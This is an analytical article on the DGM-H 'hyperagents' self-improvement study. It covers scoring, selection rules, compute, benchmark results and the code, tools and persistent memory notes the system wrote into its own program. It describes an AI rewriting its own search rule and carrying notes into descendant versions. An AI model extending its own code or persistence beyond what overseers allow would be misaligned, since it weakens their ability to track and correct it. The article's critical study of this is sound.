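A child that fails the first stage gets zero for every task it didn't attempt. In coding, a child that solves four of the first 10 tasks scores four out of 60, or about 7%, while one that solves five goes on to the other 50. If the first 10 tasks were a random sample, a version able to solve 35% of all tasks would pass only about one time in four. Bad luck on a few tasks can therefore leave a decent version with a very low score. It stays in the archive, but the loop will rarely pick it to modify.

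The bar for paper review is much lower. An agent that flipped a coin for each paper would almost certainly get at least one of 10 right. The first stage therefore removes only programs that give no usable answers, such as the initial hyperagent, whose replies were wrongly formatted.

For paper review and math grading, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues show the meta agent results on 100 training tasks, but the loop picks parents using scores on 100 different validation tasks. The researchers added the validation tasks because AI judges that imitate human decisions are more likely to overfit, meaning that they do well on the examples that shaped them and worse on new ones. Coding and robot rewards have no validation tasks, so the loop picks parents using the same results that the meta agent sees.

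### Several kinds of task in one run

The main experiment outside coding trains each hyperagent on paper review and robot rewards together. Parent selection uses the average of the two scores, so a version with 0.60 on paper review and 0.80 on robot rewards gets 0.70. Nobody tells the meta agent which task to work on, but it can read the results for both and may add something that helps with both, such as better error handling.

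A plain average gives a point on either task the same weight, however hard it is to gain. So a version that gains 0.1 on robot rewards and loses 0.1 on paper review is as likely to be selected as before.

Staged evaluation is stricter in a joint run. A child that fails the first stage in either domain gets zero on all remaining tasks in both. An agent that reviews papers very well but writes reward functions that never run would rank near the bottom of the archive. This favors generalists from the start, but it can also give a child with a good idea for one domain a low score because of an unrelated bug in the other.

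### Letting the system edit the selection rule

In a side experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the parent selection rule too, starting from one that picks parents at random. They compared these runs with runs that kept random choice throughout and runs that used the handwritten formulas. They ran each method five times on paper review and robot rewards together. The scores below are averages over the two kinds of test task, on which the initial hyperagent scored 0.030.

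| Parent selection | Test score (median run) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Edited by the system | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Handwritten | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but each method was run only five times. With five pairs of runs, the researchers' test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) can give a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold only if it is one-sided and all five differences point the same way. The order of the three methods is plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

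Random choice did surprisingly well, achieving about four-fifths of the handwritten rule's improvement. This is partly because the first gains are easy. Once a version answers in the right format, guessing gets roughly half the papers right, which adds about 0.25 to the average. Beyond that, keeping all the versions seems to matter more than choosing cleverly among them, at least over 100 iterations.

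In every run, the system replaced random choice within the first few iterations with some form of upper-confidence-bound selection. This well-known rule comes from the study of "multi-armed bandits", problems in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best average so far may never return to a better machine that happened to pay poorly at first. Under the rule, the gambler therefore adds an uncertainty bonus to each machine's average and plays the machine with the highest total. A machine's bonus shrinks as it gets more plays and grows slowly while the gambler plays other machines.

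In the hyperagents' version, the stored programs take the place of the machines, and having a child counts as a play:

total = rescaled score + weight × √( ln(all children + 1) / (own children + 1) )

Suppose the code rescales the scores of X, Y and Z so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0, and sets the weight to 1. X has a rescaled score of 1 and a bonus of 0.57, for a total of 1.57. Y has 0.8 and 1.27, for a total of 2.07. Z has 0 and 1.27, for a total of 1.27. The standard rule would pick Y with certainty, while the handwritten formulas would pick it 77% of the time.

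Later selection methods were more complex. Some picked parents at random, with probabilities based on their scores, and adjusted how much the scores counted as the run went on. Others gave bonuses to agents that were recent, unusual or among the best. Several runs produced code meant to detect stagnation. In one example, the code increases the weight on exploration by 40% when the variance of the scores falls below 0.01.

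Zhang, Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the system can improve core parts of its own search. But upper-confidence-bound selection is a textbook method, and the training data of the model that wrote the code almost certainly included it. The experiment shows that the model can recognize a situation where the rule applies and implement it. That is useful, but it is less than inventing a search method.

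The researchers say the evolved rules did no better than the handwritten one because they were complex and sensitive. The set-up may also have contributed. At each iteration, the newest version in the archive supplies the selection rule, whatever its own score. That version inherited its code from its parent, which may be on a different branch from the version that supplied the previous rule, so the rule could switch back and forth between branches. Bad rules are also hard to remove, because a version's score measures only how well it does its tasks.

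### Tokens, and why equal iterations are not equal computing

Self-modification uses 33 million tokens over 100 iterations. Evaluation uses additional tokens, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues estimate how many for each kind of task.

| Kind of task | Tasks per full evaluation | Tokens per full evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (Polyglot) | 60 | 890,000 |
| Paper review | 100 | 500,000 |
| Math grading | 100 | 110,000 |
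| Robot rewards | 6 | 6,000 |

In a joint run on paper review and robot rewards, testing used 60% of the estimated 83.6 million tokens, and nearly all of those testing tokens went to paper review.

The true figure could be lower or higher. Children that fail the first stage need much less testing than the estimate assumes. But the estimate counts only 100 papers per version, and a version that passes needs scores on both the training and the validation papers. The estimate also leaves out the physics simulation. Each reward function has to be used to train a simulated robot before it can be scored, which means up to 600 training runs over 100 iterations.

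The experiments give every method the same number of iterations, but not the same amount of computation. If every child in a run fails the first stage of paper review, testing each one takes about 53,000 tokens and the whole run uses roughly 38 million, less than half as much as a run in which every child passes. Extra model calls widen the gap, since making three calls of similar length per paper brings each full evaluation to about 1.5 million tokens. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that a meta agent could even run a small evolutionary search of its own within one iteration, limited only by the timeout.

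DGM-H may therefore have used considerably more computing than the versions it beat. Its advantage could still be real, since some of the extra computing results from producing programs that work, and a system that has stopped improving might not improve with more computing. But comparing the methods at equal iteration counts doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from better editing and how much from more computing. A fairer comparison would give each method the same number of tokens for the search, so that methods that use fewer tokens per iteration could run for more iterations. It would also limit the tokens a finished agent may use per question, because an agent that calls the model three times per paper may beat a single-call agent for that reason alone.

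## Test scores in coding, paper review and robot reward design

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran DGM-H on coding alone, and on paper review and robot reward design together. They kept a fourth task, grading Olympiad-level math solutions, to test whether a meta agent's skill carries over to new work.

### The tasks and the models

| | Coding (Polyglot) | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
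| Agent receives | A code repository and an instruction | The full text of a paper | A description of what the robot should do |
| Agent produces | Code edits | "Accept" or "reject" | A reward function in Python |
| Score | Share of tasks that pass all their tests | Share of decisions that match the conference's | How well the trained robot performs, from 0 to 1 |
| Training data | 60 tasks | 100 papers | 6 attempts at walking |
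| Validation data | None | 100 papers | None |
| Test data | 165 tasks | 100 papers | 6 attempts at raising the torso |
| Model that edits the program | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Model that does the task | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The researchers used the same coding tasks as in the DGM experiments and divided them the same way. An agent gets one attempt at each task and never sees the results of the official tests. The public Polyglot leaderboard lets an agent see those results once and then try again, so its scores aren't comparable with the ones here.

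The papers are submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR (2024 and 2025) and NeurIPS (2023 and 2024). They come from a dataset that Bingchen Zhao and others built for a system that revises papers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues chose paper review because it has no objective right answer. Reviewers disagree, and the score measures only agreement with the conference's decision.

Mintlify describes the paper samples as balanced, which would mean that the conferences accepted about half of the papers. This fits the figures from one run, in which an evolved reviewer accepted 38% of the papers that the conferences had accepted and rejected 88% of those they had rejected. Its overall accuracy was 63%, halfway between those rates, which happens only when the two groups are the same size. A reviewer that flips a coin or always gives the same answer should therefore score about 0.5.

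In the robot task, the agent writes only the reward function, which scores what the robot is doing at each moment. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then uses that function to train a new controller, a small neural network that moves the robot's legs, in a physics simulator called Genesis. The algorithm works by trial and error, adjusting the controller to collect more reward. After training, the evaluation code measures what the robot does. According to Mintlify, the robot is a four-legged Unitree Go2. Training uses 4,096 simulated copies of the robot at once and updates the controller 101 times, and the evaluation lasts 20 seconds of simulated time.

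In training, the robot has to walk forward at a commanded speed, but in the final test it has to get its torso as high as possible. The agent must write a reward function for this new goal without feedback from earlier attempts at it. It can't just reuse its training solution, because a reward function for walking doesn't teach a robot to jump.

By December 2026, newer models had superseded all four models used in these experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini match the DGM's set-up. The researchers chose GPT-4o for paper review based on cost, speed and rate limits as well as competence. In that task, a newer model writes the instructions that GPT-4o follows, and some of the improvement may depend on the difference between the two models. The absolute scores are a poor guide to what current models could do, but the comparisons between methods remain useful because the methods in the joint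 runs used the same models.

### The systems in the comparison

The fixed-improver and no-archive versions each remove one part of DGM-H. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe the fixed-improver version as a replication of ADAS, an earlier method in which a fixed meta agent programs new agents. They also tested the original DGM, with an instruction prompt written for GitHub issues.

For DGM-custom, the researchers rewrote that prompt to include the code of both the coding agent and the task agent, a description of the task, a report on the results and a log of the agent's work. The answer must give one plan to improve either agent, using the same five fields as the original. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call this customizing the DGM by hand for each domain, but the prompt they print contains no advice on judging papers or designing rewards. All the domain-specific material goes into the description,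 report and log, so adapting the prompt to another domain seems to take little work.

The researchers also tested a handmade solution for each task. For paper review, it is the reviewer from AI-Scientist-v2, a 2025 system that writes research papers and reviews them. Its long prompt reproduces the NeurIPS review form and instructs the model to rate criteria such as originality, quality and clarity, and to reject a paper if unsure. For the robot, the solution sets the reward equal to the height of the torso.

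### What five runs can show

Each method ran five times from the same starting program. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report the median of the five scores with a 95% bootstrap interval. To compute the interval, a script draws five scores at random from the original five, with repeats allowed, and takes their median. It does this 1,000 times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of those medians.

With only five runs, this procedure almost always gives an interval from the lowest score to the highest. The lowest score is the median of a draw whenever the draw contains it at least three times, which happens 5.8% of the time. The interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so the lowest score stays inside, as does the highest. In the math-grading experiment where the researchers print all five scores, the intervals run from the worst run to the best. A range like this contains the true median about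 94% of the time, close to the stated 95%.

The researchers test for significance with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It pairs the runs of two methods, ranks the five differences by size, and computes how often chance alone would favor one method so strongly. Five differences can have 32 combinations of signs. If all five favor DGM-H, the one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. If only the smallest difference favors the other method, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.063.

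A two-sided test, which allows for either method being better, doubles these values, so an exact two-sided test could never reach significance here. A common approximation gives 0.043 when the same method is better in all five pairs, but it is unreliable for so few pairs. According to Mintlify, the released analysis scripts make one-sided comparisons, which would explain the significant results.

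Pairing the runs is questionable because the third run of one method has no obvious connection to the third run of another. This matters only when the two methods' scores overlap.

### Coding: a similar gain from a lower start

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compare DGM-H's coding scores with those published for the DGM in 2025. They report training results for 50 of the 60 training tasks.

| | DGM-H | DGM |
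|---|---|---|
| Training tasks, start | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Training tasks, end | 0.340 (0.300–0.380) | 0.380 |
| Gain | 0.200 | 0.240 |
| Full benchmark, start | 0.084 | 0.142 |
| Full benchmark, end | 0.267 (0.231–0.280) | 0.307 |
| Gain | 0.183 | 0.165 |

The DGM produced the better coding agent, finishing higher on both sets of tasks. Its 0.307 on the full benchmark is better than the best of the five DGM-H runs. But DGM-H started much lower on the full benchmark and gained slightly more, about tripling its score while the DGM roughly doubled its own. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call the improvements comparable, which is fair for the size of the gains.

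An appendix describes the final test on the full benchmark as 165 unseen tasks, but the scores fit a total of 225, which is those 165 plus the 60 training tasks. For example, 19 out of 225 rounds to 0.084, but no whole number out of 165 does. The main text more accurately describes the full benchmark as consisting "largely" of unseen tasks.

If the total is 225 tasks, 175 fall outside the 50 reported training tasks, and the systems' results on them can be estimated. Both starting programs solved 7 of the 50, so the hyperagent's weaker start came entirely from the other 175, where it solved 12 and the initial DGM agent solved 25. By the end, DGM-H solved about 43 of the 175 and the DGM solved 50. DGM-H gained about 18 percentage points on these mostly unseen tasks and 20 on the 50, while the DGM gained 14 and 24. The DGM-H figures are approximate because they combine medians that may come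 from different runs, but they suggest that its coding improvements were fairly general.

This is a good result for a system that started without the DGM's handwritten advice on coding agents. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report no coding runs for the fixed-improver or no-archive versions of DGM-H. In the DGM's own experiments, a fixed improver gained 14 points on the Polyglot search tasks. Some of DGM-H's 20 points might also have come without any change to the meta agent.

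### Paper review and robot rewards: the main results

The table shows median test scores, with the interval in brackets.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Fixed-improver version | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No-archive version | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| DGM-custom | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
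| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Handmade solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

DGM-H has the highest median on both tasks. If the intervals are the ranges of the five runs, its worst run also beat the best run of the original DGM, the fixed-improver version and the no-archive version on both tasks, however the runs are paired. A test for unpaired runs would then give a one-sided p-value of 1/252, about 0.004, which is stronger evidence than the reported test can provide. Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, though the runs were given equal iterations rather than equal computing.

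The two scores in a row of the table may belong to different programs, because the code changes that the researchers print for the best reviewer and the best reward designer follow different lineages. A single program for both tasks might do worse. In the side experiment on parent selection, the worst run with the handwritten rule averaged 0.384 over the two tasks, while the worst DGM-H scores in the table average 0.473. The difference may arise because the side experiment scored a single program on both tasks, or because it used other runs.

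### Why so many reviewers scored zero

The initial agent's median score of 0.0 in paper review is far below what guessing would achieve. It scored zero because its prompt never specifies that the response must be "accept" or "reject", an interface failure that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o could give a sensible assessment of every paper and still get no credit.

A program that gives answers the scoring code can read gets about 0.5 even if it only guesses. Roughly 50 of the 71 points that DGM-H gained therefore correspond to giving readable answers, and the other 21 to judging papers better than a coin flip would. DGM-custom scores about 9 points above guessing, and the AI-Scientist-v2 reviewer about 13.

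The weaker systems mostly failed to produce readable answers. A median of 0.0 means that at least three of the five runs scored zero. The best run of the original DGM scored 0.510, so it solved the format problem but did no better than guessing. The best fixed-improver run scored 0.130, which would mean that only about a quarter of its answers were readable if half of those were right.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 100 iterations on a program without getting it to print one of two words, probably because the fixed improver's one-line prompt never points the model to past results. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe the meta agent's early behavior as "blind modification".

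Staged evaluation made this harder to escape, because unreadable reviews also cost a program part of its robot score.

DGM-H began with the same prompt, but it runs its edited meta agents. One that reads the results of earlier versions can find the format problem.

The comparison is good evidence that the meta agent improved from a very poor start. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues go further, calling self-editing and the archive "necessary for sustained improvement". That's too strong for paper review, where the failed runs show only that these particular systems rarely learned to answer in the required format. The result would have been much easier to interpret with an extra baseline that added one line to the initial agent's prompt, asking for "accept" or "reject".

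The robot results also contradict a strict reading of "necessary". The fixed-improver version's score rose from 0.060 to 0.213, about half of DGM-H's gain. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that this version showed "little to no improvement", which is true of its paper reviews but not its reward functions.

### Standing tall and jumping

A robot that stands as tall as it can scores 0.348. In the robot column, that is the score of the handmade solution, the median of DGM-custom, and the best run of both the fixed-improver and the no-archive versions.

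The handmade reward, torso height, always produces a standing robot. To jump, the robot first has to bend its legs, which lowers the torso and briefly reduces the reward. A clumsy jump can also tip the robot over, and according to Mintlify, an episode ends early if the robot tilts by more than 10 degrees. Early in training, almost any step toward jumping is worse than standing still, so the algorithm settles on standing. Researchers call this a local optimum, a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. A good reward function has to reward the intermediate movements, such as the crouch.

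Seen this way, the robot scores reflect a few distinct kinds of behavior:

- The initial agent usually writes functions that don't run, often because they refer to variables that the simulator doesn't have, or functions that run but train the robot badly. It occasionally gets something that works a little.
- The no-archive version's median of 0.116 is exactly a third of 0.348. Two standing robots and four complete failures in six attempts would give that score, though other combinations could too.
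- DGM-custom's median run scored the same as standing, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that its agents often failed to get beyond that behavior.
- DGM-H almost always produced agents whose reward functions made the robot jump. Even its worst run scored slightly more than standing.

The difference in behavior between DGM-H and DGM-custom is more interesting than the difference in their median scores, which is only 0.024. It's also the best sign in these experiments that DGM-H found something the handwritten instruction step tended to miss, but the cause is unclear. The code changes that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues print for the best reward designer are mostly about walking. One includes a recommendation to penalize the robot when its height differs from a target of about 0.32 meters, which would discourage jumping if the program applied it to the test. Running the test with each change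 removed in turn could show which ones matter.

The handmade reward is a weak baseline. It is a single line that uses the evaluation measure as the reward, and a robotics engineer who wanted a jumping robot would write something else. In the walking task, the agent is given a default reward function. If the height task works the same way, an agent could score 0.348 by copying the default, so that score would require only working code in the right format, much as 0.5 does in paper review.

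The original DGM did worse than both that and its own starting point. The initial agent scored 0.060, while at least three of the five DGM runs ended with a program that scored zero. The drop could be bad luck, since there were so few attempts per test, but the DGM clearly didn't learn to write usable reward functions.

### Does DGM-H beat a good handwritten improver?

The fixed improver is too weak a baseline to settle this, since anyone building such a system by hand would tell it about the task and the results. DGM-custom is a fairer comparison because its prompt gives a model the task, the scores and a log of the agent's work.

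DGM-H has the higher median on both tasks, by 12 points in paper review and 2.4 points in robot rewards, but neither difference is significant. The ranges overlap, with DGM-custom's best run in paper review (0.650) beating DGM-H's worst (0.590), and its best run in robot rewards (0.385) beating DGM-H's median. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that self-editing "can match or exceed" handmade mechanisms. The scores support "match", and "exceed" is plausible, especially given the jumping robots, but five runs aren't enough to establish it.

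Matching DGM-custom would still be useful, because DGM-H didn't need a person to write an instruction prompt. The original DGM scored near zero with a prompt written for a different task, and a fairly generic replacement brought its scores close to DGM-H's, so tailoring the prompt to each domain may not be essential. DGM-H could save more work on tasks where people don't know what advice to put in the prompt.

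Comparing DGM-H with DGM-custom doesn't isolate the effect of editing the meta agent either. DGM-custom's instruction step is fixed, but the coding agent that carries out the instructions still evolves, and the two systems differ in several other ways. A better comparison would keep DGM-H's loop and archive but replace the one-line improver with a carefully written one that never changes. If DGM-H still scored higher, the advantage would have to come from editing the meta agent rather than from a weak baseline.

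### Small tests and public decisions

The paper-review test has only 100 papers. At an accuracy of 0.7, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so a reviewer with a true accuracy of 70% would typically score between 65% and 75%. Repeating the run five times doesn't remove this uncertainty if every run uses the same 100 papers, and the intervals in the table reflect only the variation between runs.

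This matters for the lead over the AI-Scientist-v2 reviewer, which is 8 papers out of 100. Suppose the two reviewers disagreed on 30 papers. A lead of 8 would mean that DGM-H's reviewer was right on 19 and the other on 11. If each reviewer were equally likely to be right on each of those papers, DGM-H's would do at least that well about one time in ten. DGM-H's worst run scored 0.590, which was also below the handmade reviewer's score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues word this result carefully, saying that "several top-performing agents" beat the handmade reviewer.

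In math grading, the best evolved grader scored 0.700 on the 100 test items and 0.601 on the full benchmark, which shows how much a 100-item score can differ from the score on a larger set. A larger paper-review test would take little compute compared with the search.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also raise the concern that the models may have memorized the decisions. ICLR and NeurIPS publish which papers they accept, so this information could be in a model's training data. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, before the decisions for NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025, so the original version can't have memorized those. Its training data could have included earlier decisions, and the data for later versions could have included more. Memorization would probably raise the scores of all the methods that give readable answers, so it casts more doubt on the absolute score of 0.710 than on the comparisons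 between methods. Reporting accuracy separately for each conference year would help to check for memorization.

The researchers also say that future work should control for acceptance rates and measure the quality of reviews directly. Conferences reject most submissions, so accuracy on a balanced sample doesn't show how the reviewer would perform on a normal set of papers. And a program can predict decisions well without understanding the research, for instance from a paper's polish or number of experiments.

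The main caveat for the robot task is that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used only one robot and two goals. An agent that has learned which variables the simulator offers for that robot has already solved much of the problem. They note that the same method could average performance over more robots and objectives. According to Mintlify, the code already contains a third task for the Go2, walking backward, but a different robot would better test whether the agent has learned to design rewards in general.

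## What the system wrote into its own code

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues print many of the code changes behind these scores. Most changes to the task agent rewrite the prompt it sends to its model. Changes to the meta agent are more varied and include code for reading old results, keeping notes and planning the next edit.

### Paper review: from a persona to a checklist

The first patches for paper review fixed the answer format and gave the reviewer five criteria. In generation 39 (the system numbers versions as it makes them), the meta agent wrote a new prompt that described the model as a "rigorous and critical" reviewer, instructed it to be skeptical, listed seven warning signs such as missing baselines, and made rejection the default.

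This turned out to be unreliable. By generation 54 the meta agent had drawn a lesson from the results: "for LLMs, use structured processes, not attitude instructions". It wrote a prompt with two stages. In the first, the model checked the paper for weaknesses in novelty, methods, experiments, presentation and scope. In the second, it applied fixed rules, such as rejecting any paper with two or more significant weaknesses or a single critical flaw. The model also had to write down the main weaknesses before giving its decision.

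A persona may do little because telling a model to be harsh makes it reject more papers without helping it tell good papers from bad ones. Suppose a reviewer judges equal numbers of papers that conferences accepted and rejected, and is right about 70% of the accepted ones and 50% of the rejected ones. Its accuracy is 60%. A harsher version might be right about 50% of the accepted papers and 70% of the rejected ones, and its accuracy would still be 60%. A checklist gives the model particular faults to look for. Writing the faults down before the verdict also helps, because a language model bases each piece of text on what came before, so the verdict can draw on the list.

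The last patch that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues print for their best reviewer complicates this lesson, because it removed both stages and asked the model only for "accept" or "reject". The new prompt lists seven conditions that a paper must meet, eight possible grounds for rejection, and five steps for the model to follow. It also includes an instruction about attitude, telling the model to lean toward rejection when in doubt. The best reviewer still uses explicit criteria but no longer writes out its reasoning, so listing weaknesses before the verdict can't explain its score.

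### Robot rewards: a list of variables that exist

The most useful edit for robot rewards was a list of 11 variables available in the simulator, including the robot's position, speed and joint angles. The meta agent added it to the prompt in generation 8, with an instruction to use no others, to stop reward functions from using variables that didn't exist. The list also gave the dimensions of each variable.

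This edit probably helped because the task agent couldn't look up the simulator's variable names itself. It receives the location of the simulator's code but has no tools to open the file, so its model would otherwise have to guess the names, perhaps from code written for other simulators. The meta agent has a shell, so it can read the file and copy the names into the task agent's prompt.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that the list eliminated failures caused by invented variables. Some seem to have remained, because a later patch adds a block of "critical rules" repeating that two variables, `env.torques` and `env.dt`, don't exist. One of these rules forbids the model from checking whether a missing variable is available before using it, which is odd because in Python such a check would normally just skip the variable. The meta agent may have attributed a failure to the wrong line.

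Generations 12 and 13 tightened the rules and added sample code, typical formulas and suggested sizes for each part of the reward. For instance, the suggested weight in the prompt is 0.5 to 1.0 for following the commanded speed, but only 0.001 to 0.01 for the penalty on jerky movement. The learning algorithm adds the parts together, so if the penalty for moving is too large, the robot can collect more reward by standing still than by walking.

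### Tools for the meta agent

The tools that the meta agents wrote for themselves are mostly short pieces of Python.

| Tool | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reader | Result files from earlier versions | A success rate for the meta agent's prompt |
| Performance tracker | A version's number, kind of task and score | A saved history, summary statistics and a trend |
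| Memory | A note and a name for it | The note, with the time, in later sessions |
| Planner | The number of iterations left | Advice on how bold the next edit should be |
| Bias detector | How often a version gave each answer | A warning when one answer dominates |
| Prompt templates | A task and sometimes solved examples | A complete prompt |

The evaluation reader searches a folder for result files, takes the last ten on its list, counts successes and failures, and adds a line such as "Success rate: 40.0% (4/10)" to the prompt. This may be the most important of the tools, because the original prompt didn't mention past results. The code is rough, though. A comment describes the last ten files as recent, but Python's file search doesn't sort files by date. The code also counts a result as a failure if the file has no field called "success" or "correct", so the rate could be badly wrong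 for a task that uses other names. Even a wrong rate might be useful if it leads the model to open the files and find out why.

The planner's suggestions depend on how many iterations are left. With more than five, it suggests fundamental changes, for example to the agent's architecture. With three to five, it suggests refinements and bug fixes, and with two or fewer, only changes that are very likely to work. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that early generations made more ambitious changes than later ones, as a person with a limited budget might. The planner can't account for much of that pattern in a run of 100 iterations, because its advice stays the same for about the first 95.

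Caution is also probably the wrong advice at the end. The archive keeps the earlier versions, so a failed edit in the last iteration wastes only that iteration, while a bold edit might produce a new best version.

The bias detector catches a common failure in yes-or-no tasks, in which a program gives nearly everything the same answer. In one case, a reviewer accepted 99% of the papers and was right on 49% of them. Accuracy alone would not distinguish this reviewer from one that guesses at random, which needs a different repair. The detector counts the answers, and if nearly all are the same, the meta agent's prompt includes a warning. After the correction, the answers were more balanced and accuracy rose to 63%. The detector would miss a reviewer that guesses at random, since its answers are balanced, and it could raise a false alarm on a task where one answer is right almost every time.

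The prompt templates mainly tidy up the code. They let several prompts share the same wording, so it only has to be edited in one place.

### How the tracker measures progress

The performance tracker stores scores in a file and can report the best, worst and average so far. It also calculates whether scores are rising:

trend = mean of the last five scores − mean of the five scores before those

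The code returns nothing if it has fewer than ten scores. Suppose the last ten reviewers scored 0.50, 0.52, 0.49, 0.55, 0.54, 0.58, 0.61, 0.57, 0.63 and 0.61. The first five average 0.52 and the last five 0.60, so the trend is +0.08. Averaging makes sense because a single score from 100 papers can easily be off by 0.05.

However, the formula is fragile in this system because one broken program can make steady progress look like a decline. If the next version has a bug and scores zero, the last five scores average 0.484 and the five before them 0.536, so the trend falls to −0.052.

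A more basic problem is that the formula treats the versions as a sequence, when they form a family tree. The loop might pick a strong parent in one iteration and a weak one in the next, and children tend to score about as well as their parents, so the trend can fall even if the edits are as good as before. Comparing each version with its own parent would measure the edits better.

### Generations 55 to 66

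The memory tool saves notes in a file called `memory.json`. A meta agent can store a note under a name, list the names and retrieve a note. Storing a new note under an existing name replaces the old note.

The loop rebuilds each version from patches, so a memory file lasts only if the system saves it in a patch. A version would then inherit its ancestors' notes, but its meta agent would have to search the archive for notes from other branches.

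Zhang, Zhao and colleagues print several notes from one run, which follow an attempt to fix the paper reviewer. The notes cover three versions.

| Version | Accuracy | Share of papers accepted | Correct on accepted papers | Correct on rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 55 | 63% | 25% | 38% | 88% |
| Generation 64 | 61% | 53% | 64% | 58% |
| Generation 66 | 52% | 94% | 96% | 8% |

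The first note is from 12:43 a.m. on 7 January 2026. It describes generation 55 as the most accurate reviewer but "too harsh", since it rejected most of the papers the conferences had accepted. Generation 64 had the best balance and slightly lower accuracy. The next step listed in the note is to combine generation 55's critical reasoning with generation 64's balance. The note also lists the best robot scores of the run, 0.802 and 0.798 for walking.

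In generation 65, the system wrote a prompt asking for a reviewer who was "critical yet fair" and would "recognize strong work". Generation 66 then accepted 94% of the papers and rejected only 8% of those it should have. In a note from 1:03 a.m., the system called this a critical issue and attributed it to over-correction in generation 65.

Three minutes later, the meta agent recorded the changes it had made in response. It had given the reviewer specific triggers for rejection, told it to aim for roughly 40% acceptances and 60% rejections, and made rejection the default for borderline papers. It was aiming for an accuracy of 62–64%. In a separate file, it listed more general lessons, including that explicit criteria work better than subjective guidance and that the words "fair" and "recognize" had made the reviewer too lenient.

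Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't report how generation 67 scored, so it's unclear whether the repair worked. But the notes separate accuracy from strictness, identify a specific edit as the likely cause of the drop, and include a target that the next result could miss. The original meta agent had much less information to work with.

Some of the reasoning is weaker than it looks. The difference between 63% and 61% is two papers out of 100 and could easily be chance. The two reviewers also seem about equally good at telling good papers from bad ones. Generation 55 accepted 38% of the good papers and 12% of the bad ones, a gap of 26 points, while generation 64 accepted 64% and 42%, a gap of 22. They differ mainly in how strict they are, so combining them might not have helped much. In generation 66 the gap was only four points, a drop too large to dismiss as noise.

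The explanation about "fair" and "recognize" is a reasonable guess based on one result. It fits the earlier lesson about attitude instructions, but nobody ran the same prompt without those words.

The notes also contain a mistake. One summary lists 53% as generation 64's rejection rate, but the memory file lists it as the acceptance rate. Only the acceptance rate fits the other figures, since the average of 64% and 42% is 53%. The error is small, but a later meta agent that relied on the summary would start from a wrong number.

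### How new were these tools?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that capable systems may develop such abilities on their own when allowed to edit their own code. Nobody asked for these tools, but the starting code already supplied the inputs for two of them, the evaluation reader and the planner.

The tools are ordinary software. Programmers have written many score logs, moving averages and checks for lopsided predictions, and the model that wrote these had almost certainly seen many examples in training.

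Memory files are even less surprising. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the editing in these runs. Anthropic launched it in September 2025 along with a tool for storing notes in files that last between conversations, according to the company's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*. Cognition had to rebuild its coding agent, Devin, for the new model, partly because the model writes its thoughts and observations into files, according to timkellogg.me's *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025). A model that does this would probably start a notes file if given a shell and a long-running project.

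The paper calls the memory an "innovation", which seems too strong. The more interesting result is that a model's habit became a lasting part of a program. A model's notes and methods are ordinarily lost when a session ends unless someone has arranged to keep them, but the meta agent in DGM-H can write a method into its own code, so its descendants start with it.

### Do the tools explain the gains?

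The evidence that these tools made the meta agent better comes from reading its code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they "qualitatively attribute" the gains to features such as memory and performance tracking. They ran an experiment that separated the effect of the meta agent as a whole from that of the task agent, and the meta agent mattered most. But they did not test removing only the memory or only the tracker.

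This gap matters because useless code can survive in this system. An unused tracker can spread because it's in the same program as a good reviewer. The researchers also chose which examples to print and don't count how many runs produced each tool or how often later meta agents used it.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. One could make copies of an evolved meta agent that each lack one tool, start them all with the same task agent, and compare the results after the same number of iterations. The evaluation reader probably matters more than the memory, at least early on, when the main problem is the answer format. The archive also keeps old results even if the agent takes no notes on them.

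### Tests of agent-written memory in other systems

Other researchers have tested agents with their memory removed. Their agents mostly use memory to do tasks, whereas a hyperagent uses it to decide how to edit a program, so the results apply only indirectly to hyperagents.

Memory helps a lot in many of these tests. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark of connected tasks spread over several sessions, on which agents completed over 80% of tasks with active memory and about 45% with only a long context. This benchmark favors memory because later tasks depend on earlier ones.

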